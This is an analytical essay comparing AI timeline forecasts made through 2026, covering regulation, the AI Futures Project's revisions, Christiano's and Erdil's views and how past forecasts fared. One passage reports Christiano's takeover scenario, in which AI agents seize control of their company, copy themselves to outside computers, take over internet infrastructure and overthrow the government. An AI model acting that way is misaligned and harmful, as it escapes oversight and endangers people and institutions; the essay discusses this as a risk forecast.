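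In November, Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In October, Alexander answered the harsher charge that the warnings are a corporate plot. He pointed out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that suit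 them, so it doesn't answer Karpf's question.

President Trump has been inconsistent about AI risks and regulation. In September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. By early November, Reuters had quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave America far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and with an accord that recommends steps similar to his outside evaluators.

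Chinese officials have become more openly worried. The country's economic planning agency promised in November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. That month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

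These warnings and the hotline are reasons to raise Alexander's 15%, which already assumes that the United States is willing. They are weaker reasons to raise his 40%, which also depends on the United States changing its mind in time. A hotline for reporting accidents is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres, and the monitoring technology still needs a year or two of work while AI research speeds up.

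## How do his dates compare with other forecasts, and how have such forecasts done?

How long governments have to agree on a pause depends on when AGI arrives, and several well-known forecasters have moved their dates much earlier since June. Alexander's median of 2034 was typical when he published it. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. By the end of November, the forecasters he trusts most saw a large chance that something more powerful than AGI, as he defines it, would arrive in 2027.

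Few of these people are forecasting the same event. One person could expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and AGI in Alexander's sense in 2034, so forecasts six years apart don't necessarily conflict.

### Does he really side with Lifland?

Alexander wrote that he mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project and preferred Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo's. The group had last updated its forecasts in April, when it moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After seeing new models, Kokotajlo had cut his assumed doubling time for AI's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his to 4.5. They also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did.

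Lifland's median of mid-2030 is for full coding automation, an easier milestone than AGI. In February, in a review of the scenario's predictions, he put his median time from that milestone to superintelligence at about two years. Together these give superintelligence in mid-2032, and AGI should come before that. Medians don't add exactly when forecasts are lopsided, and Lifland's true median for superintelligence is probably somewhat later than 2032. Even so, Alexander's median for AGI is the end of 2034, so he seems to expect AGI a few years later than Lifland did.

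For 2027, however, Alexander gives a higher probability than Lifland. In August, Lifland and colleagues published fuller forecasts, in which Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. If the hazard rate is constant between those dates, the chance by the end of 2027 is about 20%. Alexander gives AGI 25% by then, although AGI requires much more than coding. Lifland's figure for 2027 was presumably even lower in April, when his median was half a year later.

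The two agree more closely about the distant future. By the same method, Lifland's August forecast gives about a 27% chance that even the Automated Coder arrives after 2045, close to Alexander's 25% for AGI. "Mostly defer" therefore fairly describes the general shape of Alexander's forecast, but not its individual numbers. His chance of AGI by 2027 is between the chances Lifland and Kokotajlo would give, and his median is later than either of theirs.

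The forecasts' conditions explain little of this. Since August, the group has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues say that some members had already been assuming this, even though the group's supplementary materials implied the opposite. Alexander assumes no pause and no catastrophe. Ordinary regulation could still slow things down under those assumptions, but it would mostly lengthen his diffusion gap.

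### What changed in November?

Less than three months after the August update, the group changed its forecasts greatly. Everyone on the team now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Lifland had previously expected an AI that could replace programmers in 2030, and now expected one that could replace researchers in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* would arrive before 2028. Such AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Alexander's AGI needs only ordinary competence at 90% of knowledge work jobs, so it should be at least as likely to arrive by then. Even the low end of the group's range is ten points above his 25%.

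The main cause was METR's estimate of how much progress had sped up at Anthropic. The group took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

The group then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

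| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
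| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The labour estimate also uses self-reports, in which people tend to exaggerate. But most of the methods ignore the further speedup from automating more of the research, so they could underestimate the pace of progress.

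February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table. Fewer than 4% of the simulations matched what METR found, so progress may be unusually fast, the model may be wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high. Keeping only the matching simulations assumes the first explanation. The dates became later when Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match a much smaller effect of AI in May. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible errors and could not say with confidence why their model had been so wrong, though they doubted that any mistakes would overturn the main conclusion.

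Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many of the forecasters who revised their views in November were correcting an old mistake, because they had not believed Anthropic and OpenAI, which had been describing their internal progress for months.

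The group's recent revisions are weak evidence that it reacts too slowly to good news about AI progress. All three of its updates since April moved its dates earlier. Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should make it now. But three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and in 2025 the group had moved its dates later.

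### Patel and Christiano

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same week, for a different main reason. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about other fields where a computer can check the answer, which partly includes AI research, but weaker evidence about most office jobs.

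Paul Christiano's warning is the most extreme of the new forecasts. He used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he set out his views in three lectures and an interview with Patel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary that, unless AI development slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano also puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can.

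Christiano's scenario builds on the Hugging Face attack. As Häggström (2026) describes it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of AI agents inside a leading company would take control of the company and copy itself to outside computers. Billions of superhumanly capable copies would then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the government. Christiano stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

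Christiano's one-in-three estimate is far above the 2% or less that Alexander's June figures imply, mostly because the two disagree about what happens after AGI. Even if AGI had arrived in November, Alexander's figures would give only about a 9% chance of reaching the point of no return within the next year. To come close to Christiano's estimate, Alexander would have to expect AI to improve or gain power much faster after AGI, however early he expected AGI to arrive.

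These revisions aren't independent. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on METR's estimate, Mowshowitz describes many others reacting to the same report, and the people involved read and interview one another. If METR's figure were wrong, several of them would have to move their dates back at the same time, though Patel's reasons would be affected least.

### Epoch AI and the slower forecasters

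In the June post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called the staff of Epoch AI "the smartest late timelines people I know of". He said he needed to study their views more, but couldn't work out why they didn't expect recursive self-improvement or strong superintelligence soon. He thought their case depended mostly on the difficulty of diffusion. After someone from Epoch told him this wasn't true, he added a correction saying so and promised to look into it more.

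The correction matters because he defines AGI by what AI is able to do, not by how widely it is used. If Epoch's case had rested on slow adoption, he could have accepted all of it without changing his dates for AGI. But if its staff doubt that AI will gain the necessary abilities soon, their case bears directly on those dates, and his discussion of diffusion doesn't answer it. Epoch's tests of AI on its own office work suggest that ability is at least part of the issue, because the models fell short even though no regulator or reluctant manager was limiting their use.

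Ege Erdil, a former Epoch researcher, forecast slower progress in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040.

Erdil takes the cautious side of this debate, but his forecast is slow only by the standards of November. He gives rapid progress in the next two years about twice the chance that Alexander did in June. Alexander's figures imply about a 9% chance that AI surpasses the top geniuses in 90% of fields by the end of 2028, assuming constant hazard rates and independent gaps. Their later dates are harder to compare because "full automation" could mean two things. If it means that machines do all the work, Erdil expects it sooner than Alexander's medians suggest for half of knowledge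 work, which they place in the 2040s. If it means only that machines could do all the work, Erdil's date is six years after Alexander's median for a much easier milestone.

The table includes the large 2023 survey of AI researchers as history, since the respondents answered before most of the progress described here.

| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Range or other figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
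| 2023 | AI researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | AGI | 2033 | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | |
| June 2026 | Alexander | AGI (90% of knowledge work jobs) | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by April 2030 |
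| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 | 10% by January 2027, 90% by January 2050 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 | 10% by June 2027, 90% by October 2070 |
| November 2026 | AI Futures team | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | |
| November 2026 | AI Futures team | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | | Slightly under 50% in 2027 |
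| November 2026 | Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | | One in three within a year |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 |

Only the Automated Coder rows can be compared directly. Even there, people who know the subject well, use the same model and constantly talk to one another disagree by 40 years about how badly progress might stall. Alexander's 25% chance of AGI after 2045 is the same kind of judgment, and a forecaster's record over the past year or two is little help in judging it.

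### How did *AI 2027* do?

The AI Futures Project made many predictions specific enough to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the progress that the AI 2027 scenario predicted on each measure with the real progress. If a benchmark score was predicted to rise by ten points and rose by five, progress ran at 50% of the predicted pace. In February, they estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

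Progress was among the slowest on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

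Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks about right when judged by the model behind it, but too fast when judged by the graph.

By July, more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%, and in August the group gave a range of 70–90%. But the method of averaging mattered about as much as the new data. February's 65% was an average over categories of prediction. The mean of the individual predictions was already 75% then, and the median was 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought these were worse indicators.

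They also used the pace to make a new forecast. In the scenario, coding is fully automated at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that progress would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff delayed the 65% estimate to mid-2028.

By the same arithmetic, Alexander's median seems cautious. In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027, 27 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, 12 months' worth of that progress had happened by August 2026, leaving 15. For AGI to arrive at the end of 2034, the remaining progress would have to take more than eight years, about 15% of the scenario's pace. However, AI research accelerates sharply in the rest of the scenario. If self-improvement stalled for lack of computing power, as Alexander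 thinks it might, progress would fall far behind the scenario even if it continued at an ordinary speed.

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures only loosely tied to what AI can do in the real world, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The figure for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. This criticism is serious because everything else in the scenario depends on that speedup. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so by the end of that year it had only reached about the level they had originally thought it started from.

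Someone from the AI Futures Project replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, which matters because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. The other half of the objection also looked weaker by November. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI's effect on research went from being what the scenario got most wrong to being five months ahead of it in less than a year. Such a large swing also suggests that no one can measure this effect well.

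The scenario's predictions without numbers did well for 2025. It described AI assistants that could order a burrito but struggled to attract users, and coding agents that were beginning to change programming. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both descriptions accurate. The predictions for mid-2026 did worse. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects into one national effort. In August, the group conceded that this had not happened and that security at leading American companies was probably weaker than predicted. The scenario's largest numerical error was in how prominent AI would be in public opinion, where the survey the group had chosen showed no progress toward the predicted level.

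Some misses of this kind are unavoidable in a scenario. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in three years is about two in three. Writers therefore have to include some surprises, and they will usually get the details wrong. It is fairer to judge a scenario on the general direction and speed of events.

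Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a longer record. Alexander listed its mistakes up to April 2025 in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo predicted that America would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. In these examples, he predicted changes in technology and policy later than they happened, and was too quick to expect an effect on society.

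### Were most forecasters too slow?

Over the past 18 months, most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with events. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that people would have forecast well if they had expected whatever these leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

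Some of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. He scored his own answers as well as other people's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
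| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a great open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | November 2026 (the Riemann hypothesis) |

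The biggest miss was in mathematics. The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before the researchers' median date. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved another of the seven two months before that. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given only a 7% chance of such a success by the end of 2027.

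He blames two mistakes for his forecasts being too slow. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When progress is exponential, the same improvement that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%.

All this is a reason to move Alexander's dates earlier, but a weaker one than the length of the table suggests. The six forecasts failed for the same reason, which is that progress sped up when most people expected it not to, so they are closer to one mistake than to six. At least one survey also overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo mention that it predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

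Forecasters also got some things right. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. So forecasters underestimated how fast AI's test scores and sales would grow, but were about right on how slowly it would change the economy. AGI in Alexander's sense lies between the two. Like a test score, it concerns ability, but the ability to do whole jobs, which tests have measured badly. The record is therefore good evidence against forecasts of slow improvement in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to replace an accountant.

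The record is also too short to test later dates, such as a forecast that AI will stall in the 2030s, though it can already show whether a forecast of slow progress in 2026 was wrong. Scoring only the forecasts that have come due therefore favors people who, like Alexander, expect a late slowdown over those who expected an early one.

### Has Alexander changed his mind?

Alexander says in a footnote to the June post that he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*. He cites an earlier statement that gave only about a 20% chance of things going as fast as the scenario, and his introduction to the scenario, where he wrote that some members of the team, including him, had medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s".

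Both support his narrower claim that he never expected AI to advance as fast as the scenario describes. MIRI made a similar point that month about nearly everyone associated with the scenario. The 20% also fits well with his current 25% for AGI by 2027. The scenario put AGI in 2027, so the lack of AGI by June 2026 was no reason to lower his estimate.

His median has probably moved later. The earlier statement described several people at once and concerned the intelligence explosion, not AGI as he now defines it, but in the scenario AI passes human level during that explosion, so the two dates should be close. Even if "early 2030s" includes 2033, his median of 2034 is later, and it could be five or more years later if he was among those who had the late 2020s in mind. His probability of an early arrival has hardly changed, so the later median suggests that he is less certain about the date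 but no more sceptical about 2027.

The footnote also calls the scenario "slightly faster than my median". In the scenario, AI passes human level in mid-2027, more than seven years before his median of the end of 2034. That gap is small only relative to the wide range of dates he considers possible. The phrase would better describe the view he expressed in 2025.

The dates in his 2025 introduction, when checked, give results similar to the group's own grading. He wrote that AI agents would improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and they did improve, though perhaps less gradually than he expected. Most of his other predictions concern 2027 and later. He also disclaimed credit for the forecast, so its successes are better evidence of his judgment about whom to trust than of his own forecasting skill.

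That choice now makes his dates earlier. *AI 2040*, the July scenario he helped to write, puts superintelligence in 2030 if governments don't intervene, a year before his modal date for AGI. If his rule is to defer to the group's current timelines, the November update implies at least a 35% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Without any news, his own 25% would have fallen to about 18% by December. Averaging the two figures gives about 26%, almost the same as his original estimate, but with a year left instead of a year and a half.

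His reader survey offers another check on his dates. He promised to report the results within a few weeks, and said he would "think hard about anything where all the smart people disagree with me". Agreement from respondents would be weak evidence for his dates, because they have already read his arguments and are mostly people who choose to read him. A large disagreement would be more informative, especially about AGI by 2027, which the most sceptical commenters were willing to bet against at long odds.
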